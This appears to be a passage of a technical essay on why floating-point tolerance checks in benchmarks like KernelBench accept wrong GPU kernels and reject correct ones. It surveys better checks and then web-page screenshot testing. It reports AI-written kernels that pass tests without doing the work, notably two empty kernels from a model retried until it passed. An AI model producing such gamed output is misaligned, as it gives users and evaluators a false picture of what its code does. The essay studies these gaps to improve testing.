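PyTorch's testing function has default tolerances for each number format. A blog post by drisspg (2025) gives the defaults for 32-bit numbers as a relative tolerance of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ and an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁵. The default tolerances are meant to allow only for rounding error, says drisspg.

Three papers report different tolerances for KernelBench. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the original absolute tolerance as 10⁻². *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) gives a later value of 10⁻⁴ for both the absolute and relative tolerances. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) gives an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and a relative tolerance of 10⁻².

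### A kernel that returns only zeros

One KernelBench task applies softmax to each row of a matrix, turning the numbers x₁, …, xₙ into the proportions

yᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ))

Each row has 393,216 numbers, drawn evenly from the range between 0 and 1. Martínez and Sorensen prove that a kernel can pass this task by filling its output with zeros:

1. Every input is at least 0 and less than 1, so every exponential is at least 1 and less than e, which is about 2.718.
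2. The sum of the exponentials is therefore at least 393,216.
3. No output can exceed e / 393,216, or about 0.000007.
4. The absolute tolerance alone allows a difference of 0.0001, about 14 times as much.

The proof holds for every draw from this range, so extra random trials would never expose the zeros. Ouyang and colleagues had expected random testing to work particularly well for AI kernels, because these have simple control flow and the main concern is whether the numbers are right.

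Martínez and Sorensen suggest that shorter rows or larger inputs, such as numbers between 0 and 10, would prevent this. Shorter rows do help, since zeros start to fail once a row has fewer than about 15,800 numbers between 0 and 1. But inputs between 0 and 10 would not be enough at the full row length, because the sum of the exponentials grows along with the largest one. The largest output would be about 10 / 393,216, or 0.000025, still well within the tolerance. The range would have to extend to about 40.

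The same audit found three other faulty softmax kernels that KernelBench accepted. One lacked a barrier between threads that share data, another skipped half of the output positions in its final loop, and the third stored every value one place too far to the right. On a smaller matrix, the last two produced errors of up to 0.00077 and 0.00065, several times the tolerance. A race detector from Nvidia caught the missing barrier, but it also reported races in Nvidia's own optimised matrix kernels, which may have been false alarms.

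These examples show that very different mistakes can pass for the same reason. Martínez and Sorensen chose softmax because it was a particularly bad case, so we can't infer from it how common such failures are.

Small outputs were already a known problem. METR had removed 45 of the 250 tasks from its own version, including those whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01. The update from Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab fixed tasks of this kind, but it also enlarged many arrays so that kernels would run long enough to time accurately. A longer softmax row has smaller outputs, so enlarging the arrays can weaken the correctness check, and the all-zeros kernel passes the updated version.

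### A textbook kernel that fails

Martínez and Sorensen also submitted a simple, correct kernel for multiplying a matrix by a vector. Each output is the sum of 1,048,576 products, which the kernel adds one at a time from left to right. KernelBench rejected it because one output differed from PyTorch's by 53.5.

The outputs must be much larger than the paper's "of order one", which would make a difference of 53.5 an enormous error. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, as Du and colleagues describe, the products average 1/4 and each output is about 262,000, so the difference is about 0.02%. With both tolerances at 10⁻⁴, the check allows a difference of about 26, and the kernel's is about twice that.

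Rounding in the running total is enough to cause this. As the total approaches 262,000, the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers is 1/64. Adding a product smaller than half that gap leaves the total unchanged, and larger products are in effect rounded to a multiple of the gap. These errors build up over hundreds of thousands of additions. PyTorch does not specify the order in which it adds the products, but fast methods often add them in small groups and then combine the group totals, which avoids adding so many small numbers to a large one.

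The researchers then changed only how the kernel added the products, using Kahan's compensated summation. This method keeps whatever the last addition lost in a second variable and includes it in the next addition. In the earlier example of the total stuck at 16,777,216, the first extra 1 would still leave the total unchanged, but the second variable would hold it. The next step would add 2 and reach 16,777,218.

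With this change, the largest difference from PyTorch fell to about 0.03, about twice the gap of 1/64 between neighbouring numbers, and the kernel passed. If the outputs had been near 1, a difference of 0.03 would have been about 150 times the allowed amount, and the improved kernel would have failed too.

Martínez and Sorensen point out that nobody can tell in advance whether the textbook kernel or PyTorch is closer to the true answer. Here, the textbook kernel was probably less accurate, because the improved kernel uses a more accurate method of adding and nearly agrees with PyTorch. The rejection is wrong if the task is to compute the right function, but reasonable if an error of 0.02% is too large for the intended use. The task does not specify which standard applies.

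The failure also depends on the inputs. When the researchers tried to reproduce it on a similar task with shorter sums, the random numbers did not produce a large enough error.

Five other kernels failed because they multiplied numbers less precisely than the reference did. Language models had written them in Triton, a language for GPU kernels. On recent Nvidia hardware, Triton's matrix multiplication uses a format called TensorFloat-32 (TF32) by default. TF32 keeps only 10 of the 23 binary digits that a 32-bit number stores after its leading digit. Near 1, the numbers it can represent are about 0.001 apart, so 1.0003 becomes 1. Multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix, which should leave it unchanged, can therefore change it.

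All five kernels failed with tolerances of 10⁻⁴ and passed with 10⁻³. They also passed at 10⁻⁴ after the researchers changed one setting to make Triton use full 32-bit multiplication, which is considerably slower. According to PyTorch, it uses the less precise TF32 format by default for convolutions but not for matrix multiplication. So the reference for one task can contain the same rounding that makes the check reject a kernel in another.

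Results also vary with the hardware. On one type of AMD graphics processor, TF32 matrix multiplication rounds down as it adds, so its results tend to be slightly too low. Nvidia's version rounds to the nearest number, and its typical error is between a third and a half as large. A tolerance set tightly for one manufacturer's hardware may reject the same program on another's.

### Why no single tolerance works

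The following table applies each published setting to the all-zeros softmax and the textbook matrix kernel. The verdicts come from putting the numbers above into the formula.

| Setting | Absolute tolerance | Relative tolerance | Softmax kernel that returns only zeros | Textbook matrix kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original KernelBench | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | Accepted | Accepted; about 2,600 allowed |
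| Updated KernelBench | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | Accepted | Rejected; about 26 allowed |
| KernelBench according to Sarkar | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | Accepted | Accepted; about 2,600 allowed |
| PyTorch's 32-bit default | 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | Accepted | Rejected; about 0.3 allowed |

All four settings accept a kernel that does none of the computation. The strictest setting also rejects a kernel that sums the correct products with an error of 0.02%.

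Dividing the check by |y| shows how large an error it allows in proportion to the right answer:

|x − y| / |y| ≤ atol / |y| + rtol

As y gets smaller, the right-hand side grows. Du and colleagues measured the effect for softmax with the original tolerance of 10⁻². For a row of 64 numbers, an output could pass with a relative error of up to 39%. For a row of 393,216, the error could reach about 2,500 times the correct value. An output of zero has a relative error of 100%, so it fails on the short row but passes on the long one.

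Log-softmax, which takes the logarithm of the same proportions, is much easier to check. With 393,216 numbers in a row, its outputs are around −13, so an output of zero would fail. The tolerance hid 28 inserted faults in softmax and nine in log-softmax, although the two calculations have the same structure.

A lower absolute tolerance would expose more faulty softmax kernels, but it would also reject correct kernels whose positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Testers could instead keep the tolerance and use larger inputs to make the outputs bigger, but this also stops working beyond a certain point.

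The sum of the three numbers from the start (100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000) can come out as 0 or 1 depending on the order of addition, and no reasonable tolerance would treat those results as equal. If the last number is positive instead, both orders give 200,000,000. The rounding error is again 1, but it is tiny compared with the result.

Du and colleagues found the same pattern in sums of 4,096 terms. When they multiplied inputs of mixed sign by 300, rounding alone pushed a correct kernel outside the 10⁻² tolerance. Inputs of the same sign could be far larger without causing this, because the outputs grew too, which increased the allowed differences.

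Testers can easily cross this limit without noticing. The researchers rebuilt a published random-testing method that used magnitudes spanning six powers of ten, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. They had made the same mistake in an early version of their audit, when they guessed that KernelBench-Verified multiplied normally distributed inputs by 10,000 and found that it rejected correct kernels. The benchmark actually multiplied its inputs by 3, which is safe.

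Tightening the tolerance does catch more faults. In Du and colleagues' audit, KernelBench-Verified's tighter tolerance, 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻², raised the detection rate by 4.5 percentage points, slightly more than its four sets of scaled inputs did together.

Sarkar went further and set a separate absolute tolerance for each operation and number format, based on the errors that correct kernels produce. In the published examples, the new tolerances were 7 to 2,184 times tighter than the old ones, which suggests that a single value fits the operations poorly. The detection rate rose from 73.2% to 82.4% across 2,467 test cases with faulty kernels, but almost a fifth of these cases still passed. Wrong rejections also rose, from 0 to 20 across 1,882 cases with correct kernels.

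### Ill-conditioned problems and inaccurate algorithms

Two programs can disagree because one of them calculates badly or because the problem is ill-conditioned, which means that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the correct answer.

For a sum, a simple number measures this sensitivity:

κ = (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|) / |x₁ + … + xₙ|

If every term changes by at most a fraction ε, the sum changes by at most a fraction κε. When all the terms are positive, κ is 1, so changing each term by up to 0.01% changes the sum by no more than 0.01%. For 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000, κ is about 200 million. Increasing the first number by one part in 100 million doubles the answer. Inputs often contain errors of that size from measurements or earlier rounding, so even exact addition could give a useless result.

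Sets of equations can behave in the same way. The equations

x + y = 2

x + 1.0001y = 2

have the solution x = 2 and y = 0. If the 2 in the second equation becomes 2.0001, the solution changes to x = 1 and y = 1. PyTorch warns that its equation solvers may silently return wrong answers to problems like this, and that the answers may vary between devices. Using 64-bit numbers often helps, but not always.

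In the textbook matrix kernel, by contrast, all the products are positive, so the sum is well-conditioned and small errors in the terms cannot explain a difference of 53.5. The loss of accuracy comes from the order of addition, and a better algorithm removes almost all of it.

A large disagreement between two programs on a well-conditioned problem shows that at least one of them contains a mistake or uses an inaccurate method. Two careful programs may disagree by just as much if the problem is ill-conditioned.

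### When the reference is less accurate

The formula measures distance from the reference, not from the true answer, so a kernel can fail even when it is more accurate than the reference.

PyTorch's documentation gives a simple example. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared components. A vector with two components of 10²⁰ has a length of about 1.4 × 10²⁰, but the squares are 10⁴⁰. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the length fits but the squares don't, and PyTorch returns infinity. The problem is well-conditioned, since changing both components by 1% changes the length by 1%. A kernel that divided the components by the largest one before squaring, and multiplied by it after taking the square root, would return the right length. Its output would not match the reference, which is infinity.

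Du and colleagues found two whole-network tasks in KernelBench whose references are too inaccurate to judge other programs. They ran each reference in 32-bit arithmetic, as the benchmark does, and then in the more precise 64-bit arithmetic. The two sets of results differed by more than the benchmark's own tolerance of 10⁻².

In one task, based on the Mamba-2 network, the reference takes exponentials of running totals, and its outputs reach 10²⁰. The 32-bit version was outside the tolerance at 352 positions. The calculation responsible has "unstable" in its name in the original code, but earlier audits of the benchmark had not connected this with the correctness check.

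The other task applies softmax and then batch normalisation, which subtracts the average and divides by the spread. When softmax outputs are nearly equal, their spread is tiny, so this division greatly magnifies rounding errors. The 32-bit reference differed from the 64-bit one by up to 0.74, and the difference exceeded the tolerance at 9,379 positions. The researchers had rejected one of their own kernels on this task, although its output was closer to the 32-bit reference than the 32-bit reference was to the 64-bit one.

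They conclude that scores on both tasks are noise. The check may still favour kernels that repeat PyTorch's operations in the same order, because these can reproduce its rounding errors and pass while more accurate kernels fail.

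## What checks floating-point code better?

A tester can sometimes avoid choosing a tolerance by using inputs on which floating-point arithmetic is exact.

### Checks that need no tolerance

A 32-bit floating-point number can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, without rounding. If the inputs to a sum of products are small whole numbers, every product and partial sum is a whole number too. As long as none exceeds 2²⁴ in size, no step needs rounding, and all correct kernels must agree exactly, whatever order they add in.

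In the task on which KernelBench rejected a textbook matrix kernel, each output is the sum of 1,048,576 products. If the inputs are whole numbers from −4 to 4, no product exceeds 16 in size, and 1,048,576 × 16 is exactly 2²⁴, so no partial sum can exceed the limit. The textbook kernel would then match PyTorch exactly. If the tester also avoids zero as an input, a kernel that skips a single product must give a wrong answer.

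Whole-number inputs can reveal lost precision too. The 16-bit format that many kernels use can represent every whole number exactly only up to 2,048, and it rounds 2,049 to 2,048. A kernel that stores its totals in 16 bits will therefore fail the test if any total is odd and above 2,048. KernelBench's tolerance hid most of these faults.

The method doesn't work for exponentials, square roots or most divisions, because their results are rarely whole numbers. It also can't show how much accuracy a kernel loses when rounding occurs. The textbook kernel would pass, although it is off by about 0.02% on ordinary inputs.

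For softmax, a tester can use the rule that the proportions in each row add up to 1. The kernel that returns only zeros fails this test even if the tester accepts any total between 0.9 and 1.1. But a kernel that calculates the right proportions and stores them in the wrong order passes. A rule about pairs of outputs catches it:

yᵢ / yⱼ = e^(xᵢ − xⱼ)

If every pair in a row satisfies this rule and the row adds up to 1, it must be the correct softmax. The rule still needs a tolerance for rounding, but a purely relative one, which gives small outputs no extra leeway, is enough unless an output is so small that it rounds to zero.

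Other checks have a yes-or-no answer. A tester can run a kernel twice on the same input and compare every bit, or try it on arrays of a new size. The tester can also check that NaN ("not a number", the result of calculations such as 0 ÷ 0) and infinity appear in the same positions as in the reference output. The checker in *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) compares these positions and also requires operations that do no arithmetic to match the reference output bit for bit.

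### Tolerances derived from the computation

When rounding is unavoidable, a tester can calculate how much of it to expect. Each operation on 32-bit numbers changes the result by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, gives the standard worst-case bound for a sum of n products:

|computed − exact| ≤ nu / (1 − nu) · (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|)

This allows for every rounding error pushing the total in the same direction. If the errors are random and average zero, most of them cancel, and the likely error grows only with the square root of n:

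|computed − exact| ≤ about λ√n · u · (|x₁y₁| + … + |xₙyₙ|)

A larger λ makes it less likely that a correct kernel will exceed the limit.

In the matrix task, n is 2²⁰, and with inputs between 0 and 1 the products add up to about 262,000. The worst-case error bound is then about 17,500, and the square-root estimate is 16λ. If the errors are random in this sense, then with λ = 7 each output of a correct kernel has at least a 99.995% chance of being within 112 of the exact answer.

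The table compares these limits with KernelBench's tolerances. The last column is for an otherwise accurate kernel that leaves out 1,000 of the products, which makes it wrong by about 250.

| Rule | Difference allowed | Textbook kernel, off by 53.5 | Kernel that skips 1,000 products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KernelBench | About 2,600 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Updated KernelBench | About 26 | Rejected | Rejected |
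| Worst-case bound | About 17,500 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Square-root estimate, λ = 7 | About 112 | Accepted | Rejected |

Of the four checks, only the square-root estimate accepts the correct kernel and rejects the faulty one. But a kernel that skips just 50 products passes all four, even though its result is off by about 12. Testing with whole-number inputs would catch this error.

The square-root estimate can also reject a correct kernel if the errors aren't random. When a total is stuck at 16,777,216, every addition of 1 loses exactly 1, so the errors never cancel. Shi warns that arrays of identical values can break the assumption of random errors in this way.

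**Comparing with 64-bit arithmetic.** Both limits measure the distance from the exact answer, so the tester needs a reference much more accurate than the kernel. Running the reference program in 64-bit arithmetic usually provides one. In an example from Shi, a kernel that works with 16-bit numbers returned 0.00146484, and the 64-bit reference gave about 0.00146491. PyTorch's 16-bit version returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. PyTorch's default check rejected the kernel because its result differed too much from that version's.

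*MetaKernelBench* (2026) measures the errors of both the kernel and the reference against the 64-bit result. It accepts a kernel if the kernel's largest error is at most three times the reference's, with a small minimum allowance. This rule would reject the all-zeros softmax, but it is lenient when the reference is inaccurate.

**Setting a limit for each output.** Shi's tool, numoracle, extends these calculations from single sums to whole kernels. The tester writes a short reference program that specifies where the kernel may round and to what format. The tool then uses the actual inputs to calculate a separate limit for each output.

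Shi tested it on 13 operations from three widely used kernel libraries. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two types of graphics processor. It detected 116 of 124 deliberately altered kernels, while four fixed tolerances detected between 59 and 83.

Fixed tolerances did worse than numoracle even after careful tuning. Shi tried 400 ways of tuning them for one of the libraries. Those that rejected at most 1% of correct runs caught no more than 31 of the library's 53 altered kernels, while numoracle caught 50. Shi also tested the rule behind Sarkar's calibrated tolerances, which multiplies the 95th percentile of the errors from earlier correct runs by 1.5. It rejected between 31% and 41% of later correct runs, depending on the library.

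Developers also tend to loosen hand-picked tolerances over time. From the histories of 11 kernel libraries, Shi estimates that they loosened them about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test for the library vLLM allowed an absolute difference of 0.5 and missed a fault that made the code read from the wrong place in memory. The new tool detected that fault in all 120 runs.

The tool still needs suitable inputs. Three of the eight faults it missed put a small constant in the wrong place in a normalisation step. This changes the result by about one part in a million on ordinary data, which is within normal rounding, but by orders of magnitude on rows of very small numbers, where the tool caught it every time. For some extreme inputs, the tool's results on correct kernels were inconclusive.

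Checking the outputs typically takes about 80 times as long as running the kernel. Someone also has to decide what rounding the reference program permits. If it permits 16-bit totals, a kernel that keeps its totals in 16 bits counts as correct.

A simpler improvement is to check each operation separately. *MKEvolve* (2026) reports that for one block of several operations, an absolute tolerance of 10⁻³ rejected every correct output, while 10⁻² missed two of five faults.

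### The dispute over fuzzing

Fuzzing means testing a program on many automatically generated inputs. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) fuzzed 24 kernels, 15 of them correct and nine with faults of a kind that language models make. The fuzzer varied the array sizes, deliberately including awkward ones such as 1, 3 and 1,025, and compared the results with a 64-bit reference. It caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones.

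One of the faults affects only some row sizes. Some softmax kernels fill the unused places in a block with minus infinity, whose exponential is 0, but the faulty kernel used 0, whose exponential is 1. With a row of three zeros in a block of four, it gives each proportion as 1/4 instead of 1/3. A row that fills the block exactly leaves no unused places, so the answer is right. The kernel failed 13 of 30 random cases, but none of the ten with regular sizes.

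However, Sarkar wrote the faults, and some were easy to find. One kernel omitted a factor of 0.5 and so doubled every output. It passed the fixed-size check used for comparison, but KernelBench's tolerance would have caught it on inputs of ordinary size. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much fuzzing would add to KernelBench.

Du and colleagues rebuilt this method, and their version rejected correct kernels 107 times. But the two fuzzers seem to have used different inputs. Du and colleagues chose a very wide range of magnitudes, while the default inputs in Sarkar's companion paper, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026), are numbers drawn uniformly between −10 and 10. Du and colleagues wrote that no code was available, but Sarkar's paper links to public code.

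The companion paper also compares several ways of choosing inputs, using ten faulty kernels and 16 correct ones with eight runs each:

| Inputs | Faulty runs caught | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Regular sizes only | 64% | 0% |
| Default mix of sizes | 71% | 0% |
| Small, awkward sizes only | 78% | 0% |
| Extreme values, including NaN and infinity | 99% | 94% |

The 99% is almost meaningless because a checker that rejected everything would score 100%. Most of the wrong rejections happened because the checker failed any kernel that returned NaN, even when the reference returned NaN in the same place.

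So the 107 wrong rejections are good evidence against using a very wide range of magnitudes with a fixed tolerance, but weak evidence against Sarkar's default method, which varies the sizes and keeps the values moderate.

### Is NaN handling part of the contract?

In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha tested 2,638 kernels written by a language model. The project that produced the kernels had recorded a speedup for each one, which they took as a sign that the kernel had passed the project's tests. KernelBench's original check accepted 93.7% of them.

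Shah and Shrestha found that 1,043 of the kernels (39.5%) failed at least one check that uses no tolerance. The most common failure, in 868 kernels, was returning an ordinary number where the reference returns NaN or infinity. Excluding that check, 229 kernels (8.7%) still failed at least one other. Some gave different results on repeated runs, while others crashed or reused the same memory for every output. One matrix kernel ran about four times as fast as the reference partly because it returned the same storage each time, so a second call would overwrite the first result.

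The headline figure should be 39.5% or 8.7%, depending on how a replacement kernel must handle NaN. Given NaN and a number, many GPU maximum functions return the number. A ReLU kernel that takes the maximum of x and 0 can therefore turn NaN into 0, whereas PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN.

Shah and Shrestha argue that the reference defines what a kernel must do, because each kernel is supposed to replace a particular piece of PyTorch code. NaN is also a useful warning during training. One of their models produced NaN at about step 250 because a decay factor had risen above one. If a kernel had replaced the NaN with an ordinary number, training would have continued with corrupted values.

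However, the researchers put the NaNs into the inputs themselves, and they acknowledge that a kernel's author may never have meant to support such inputs. PyTorch's documentation doesn't guarantee what its own linear algebra functions do with NaN or infinity. The researchers also left a similar check, on extremely small numbers, out of their headline figure. Many kernels deliberately round these numbers to zero, and the researchers accepted that a reader might call this a convention.

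For a kernel that will replace PyTorch code in training, it makes sense to require the same NaN handling and to state that requirement in the task. The 8.7% figure is the fairer estimate of how many accepted kernels are wrong regardless of what the task meant by NaN. It leaves out kernels that gave wrong values on other inputs, because those checks need a tolerance. It also leaves out most of the kernels that failed on new array sizes, which were 18.1% of those the test applied to.

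The tool in *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) checks whether the kernel and the reference agree at a single position in the output for all inputs. It found faults in 600 of 6,988 AI-written kernels (8.6%) that had passed random testing. The similarity to 8.7% is probably a coincidence, since the kernels and the checks were different.

### Separating concurrency from rounding

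A difference between two GPU kernels may come from a race between threads, a harmless change in the order of addition or a mistake in the formula. Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, separate these causes in three steps:

1. **Test for repeatability.** A tool runs the kernel several times on the same input and delays some of its memory operations. Any difference in the results, even in one bit, counts as a failure.
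2. **Remove the concurrency.** If the kernel is repeatable but doesn't match the reference exactly, an agent rewrites both programs with as little concurrency as possible. Each rewritten program must match its original bit for bit on every test.
3. **Compare the formulas.** Agents then try to prove that the two simpler programs would give the same answer in exact arithmetic, where the order of addition makes no difference.

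In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a kernel for each of KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks, retrying until it passed the benchmark's tests. Fifteen kernels matched the reference bit for bit. Two were empty and did no computation.

The empty kernels that Vedadi Gargary and colleagues present as evidence against tolerances may have passed because of the test inputs. The two tasks were ELU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged, and hardtanh, which leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, as Du and colleagues report, a program that returns its input gives exactly the right answer in both tasks. Tests would catch such a program if they included negative inputs for ELU and inputs above 1 for hardtanh.

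The researchers took 14 of the remaining kernels through the whole process and completed the proof for 11. Two of the other three used instructions the proof tool didn't support. The third replaced an exponential with an approximation, which may be accurate enough in practice but is a different formula in exact arithmetic.

The proof can also miss numerical faults, so a tester still needs to check accuracy separately. The step that protects softmax from overflow makes no difference in exact arithmetic, so a kernel that leaves it out would count as equivalent. A kernel that keeps its totals in 16 bits could also count as equivalent.

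The researchers tested the repeatability check by inserting 143 synchronisation faults, and it caught 92. Of the 51 it missed, three were in code that never ran and 28 never changed the final result. The other 20 involved threads within the same group of 32, which the tool's delays cannot separate.

Ninety of the 92 showed up when the researchers repeated the run without any delays. Real faults were harder to find. In three programs that each combine many steps of a language model into one large kernel, the tool found four previously unreported problems, and only one appeared reliably without delays. Two of the four were clear bugs. In the other two, when the program ran out of room, the order in which groups of threads finished determined which parts of the input it dropped. Whether that is a bug is still under discussion.

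The repeatability test took about a minute and a half for a typical kernel. The full process took well over two hours and used 5.7 million agent input tokens, so it is better suited to a final check than to checking every revision.

### Fixing the order of operations

Programmers can make every run add its numbers in the same order instead of allowing for differences in rounding. Many GPU kernels already do this. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data normally gives identical bits. Results vary when threads add to a shared total as they finish, but language models rarely need such additions when generating text.

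Users still get varying results because a server processes several people's requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the kernels divide up long sums, so the additions for the same request can happen in a different order when the server is busier.

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 numbers into four groups of 250 when the server is quiet and use fewer groups when it is busy. A batch-invariant kernel with a fixed group size of 256 always divides them into three groups of 256 and one of 232.

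The researchers asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off. The ordinary kernels produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were the same.

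This reproducibility made the system slower. The batch-invariant matrix multiplication performed about 20% worse than Nvidia's library. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first reproducible version and 42 seconds after an improvement. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that this approach requires new kernels and slows down every request, even those that don't need reproducible answers. Even so, the developers of SGLang, a widely used system for running language models, have built on the method, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

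Another approach, a form of reproducible summation, keeps the running total in a number wide enough to hold every digit exactly and rounds only once, at the end. For 32-bit inputs, this takes 277 binary digits plus some room for carrying. Every addition is then exact, as it is with small whole numbers, so the order doesn't affect the result, but each addition takes much more computation.

Reproducible arithmetic lets a tester compare a program with an earlier version bit for bit, so even a tiny unintended change shows up. It helps less when the new version deliberately adds in a different order to run faster, because only exact summation would keep the results the same. A reproducible result can also be inaccurate. For example, the textbook matrix kernel always adds from left to right, so it returns the same inaccurate total every time.

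## Why is visual correctness hard to assert?

Unlike a numerical test, a test of a web page's appearance often has no reference to compare with. Many interface tests also never examine the finished image.

### From document to pixels

Suppose a shop's checkout page has a "Place order" button and a cookie notice at the bottom of the window. A browser turns the page's code into an image in stages, which Kosaka describes in *Inside look at modern web browser (part 3)*:

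| Stage | What the browser does | A fault that can start here |
|---|---|---|
| Document tree | Reads the HTML and builds a tree of elements | The button is missing |
| Style | Finds the colour, font and other settings of each element | The label is white on a white button |
| Layout | Calculates the size and position of each element | The label is wider than the button |
| Painting | Sets the order in which to draw the elements | The notice covers the button |
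| Rasterising and compositing | Turns the drawing instructions into pixels and combines the layers | The letters look uneven on one machine |

Chrome splits the work further, into the 12 stages that Harrelson lists in *RenderingNG architecture*. Each stage builds on earlier results, so a small change can spread. A slightly wider font can push one word onto a new line, which moves every paragraph below it. A test that uses only the document tree cannot detect a fault that starts in a later stage.

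### Tests of the document tree

A typical interface test looks in the document tree for a button labelled "Place order", sends it a click event and checks that the order goes through. This test can pass even if a cookie notice covers the whole button, because the tree doesn't record what the browser draws on top.

Developers often run small tests in jsdom, a program that imitates a browser's document tree but has no layout engine. According to web.dev's *The testing environment*, jsdom can't be used to check where an element is on the page. It returns zero for many layout properties, according to its documentation, so a test that two buttons line up on the left would compare 0 with 0 and pass, whatever the style sheet contained.

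Other tools run tests in a real browser, which does calculate the layout, but their definitions of "visible" are narrow. Playwright's *Auto-waiting* defines an element as visible if its box has some area and its style doesn't mark it as hidden, so a completely transparent button counts as visible. The default check in version 16 of Cypress, a similar tool, treats a transparent button as hidden. But according to Cypress' *Interacting with Elements*, the check counts an element as visible even when another element covers it, its container cuts it off, or it has scrolled out of view.

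Clicks are stricter, because both tools first check whether another element would receive the click instead. Cypress checks the centre of the button, after trying to scroll the button clear of anything covering it. If the notice covers the left 90 pixels of a 200-pixel button, the centre is free and the click succeeds, although customers can't read the start of the label. Both tools have an option to skip the check.

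### Baseline screenshots

A baseline screenshot is an approved image of a page that tests compare with later renderings. It shows the result of every rendering stage, so the comparison can reveal a covered button or a wrong colour. The difficulty is deciding how much change to allow.

Two settings control this in Playwright's *SnapshotAssertions*. The first is a colour threshold t, from 0 to 1, above which a pixel counts as changed. The second is a limit r on the share of changed pixels. The page passes if

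(pixels whose colour difference exceeds t) ÷ (all pixels) ≤ r

An image of 1280 × 720 pixels has 921,600 pixels, so a test that allows 1% of them to change will tolerate 9,216 changed pixels. A 90 × 90 icon (8,100 pixels) or a 200 × 40 "Place order" button (8,000 pixels) can therefore disappear without failing the test.

The same limit can reject a correct page. Suppose the page contains 2,000 letters, and a new version of the font changes five pixels in each. The test counts 10,000 changed pixels and fails, although no reader would notice the difference.

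A percentage limit on changed pixels also allows larger faults on longer pages. In a screenshot of 1,280 × 7,200 pixels, 1% is 92,160 pixels, so a test with that limit could pass even if a 300 × 300 photograph were missing. Testers can set a fixed number of pixels instead, but this still treats a changed pixel in the price of an order the same as one in the background.

The colour threshold can also hide faults. Playwright compares images with pixelmatch, a library that estimates how different two colours look to people. At Playwright's default threshold of 0.2, a white background can darken to light grey, from 255 to 203 in each colour channel, and no pixel counts as changed. Setting r to zero would not catch this, because the threshold has already discarded the difference.

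Lowering both settings makes the test sensitive to the machine that runs it. Font rendering is the main reason screenshots differ between machines, according to Vitest's *Visual regression testing*. Playwright's *Visual comparisons* also lists the operating system, the hardware and whether a laptop is running on battery power. It advises testers to make every comparison in the environment that produced the baseline. This reduces false alarms, but the test does not check how the page looks on other machines.

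Some content, such as advertisements, changes on every visit. A tester can hide it before taking the screenshot. If a style setting makes the element invisible but keeps its space, the rest of the page stays in place and the test still checks everything except the hidden content.

The baseline image can itself be wrong. When no baseline exists, Playwright takes screenshots until two in a row match, and saves the last one. The match shows that the page has stopped changing, but not that it looks right. If a cookie notice covers a button in that first image, later versions with the same fault will pass, and the test will fail when somebody moves the notice. The developer must then run one command to update the baseline, and if they don't check the new images, any faults in them become part of it.

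**The number of images.** A page can look right in one setting and wrong in another. With 4 window widths, 2 colour themes, 3 languages and 5 states, such as an empty basket or a failed payment, one page needs

4 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 120 images

Suppose the German label for "Place order" is too long for the button only at the narrowest width and when the page shows an error message. The fault appears in two of the 120 images, one for each theme. Testing three browsers raises the total to 360, because each browser needs its own baselines. If a developer deliberately changes the page's header, every image changes. Reviewing the 120 images for one browser at 30 seconds each takes an hour, and the reviewer has to notice any accidental change among the intended ones.

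### Image-similarity scores

Counting changed pixels works badly when a program recreates a page from a picture, since even a good copy will differ in thousands of places. Researchers therefore often use scores that measure overall resemblance. *DesignBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes two common ones, structural similarity and CLIP, among its measures of AI-written web pages.

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares small windows at matching positions in two images. For windows x and y, it is

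SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ measures how much the brightness of the two windows varies together, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows.

That average hides small faults. Suppose the 90 × 90 icon disappears from a plain background. With windows 11 pixels wide, about 10,000 of the 921,600 windows are affected, those centred on the icon or within five pixels of it. Even if all of them scored 0, the image would score about 0.989. The usual version also converts both images to grey first, so it cannot distinguish a red warning from a green one of the same brightness.

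CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions. It converts each image into a list of numbers, a and b, and the similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

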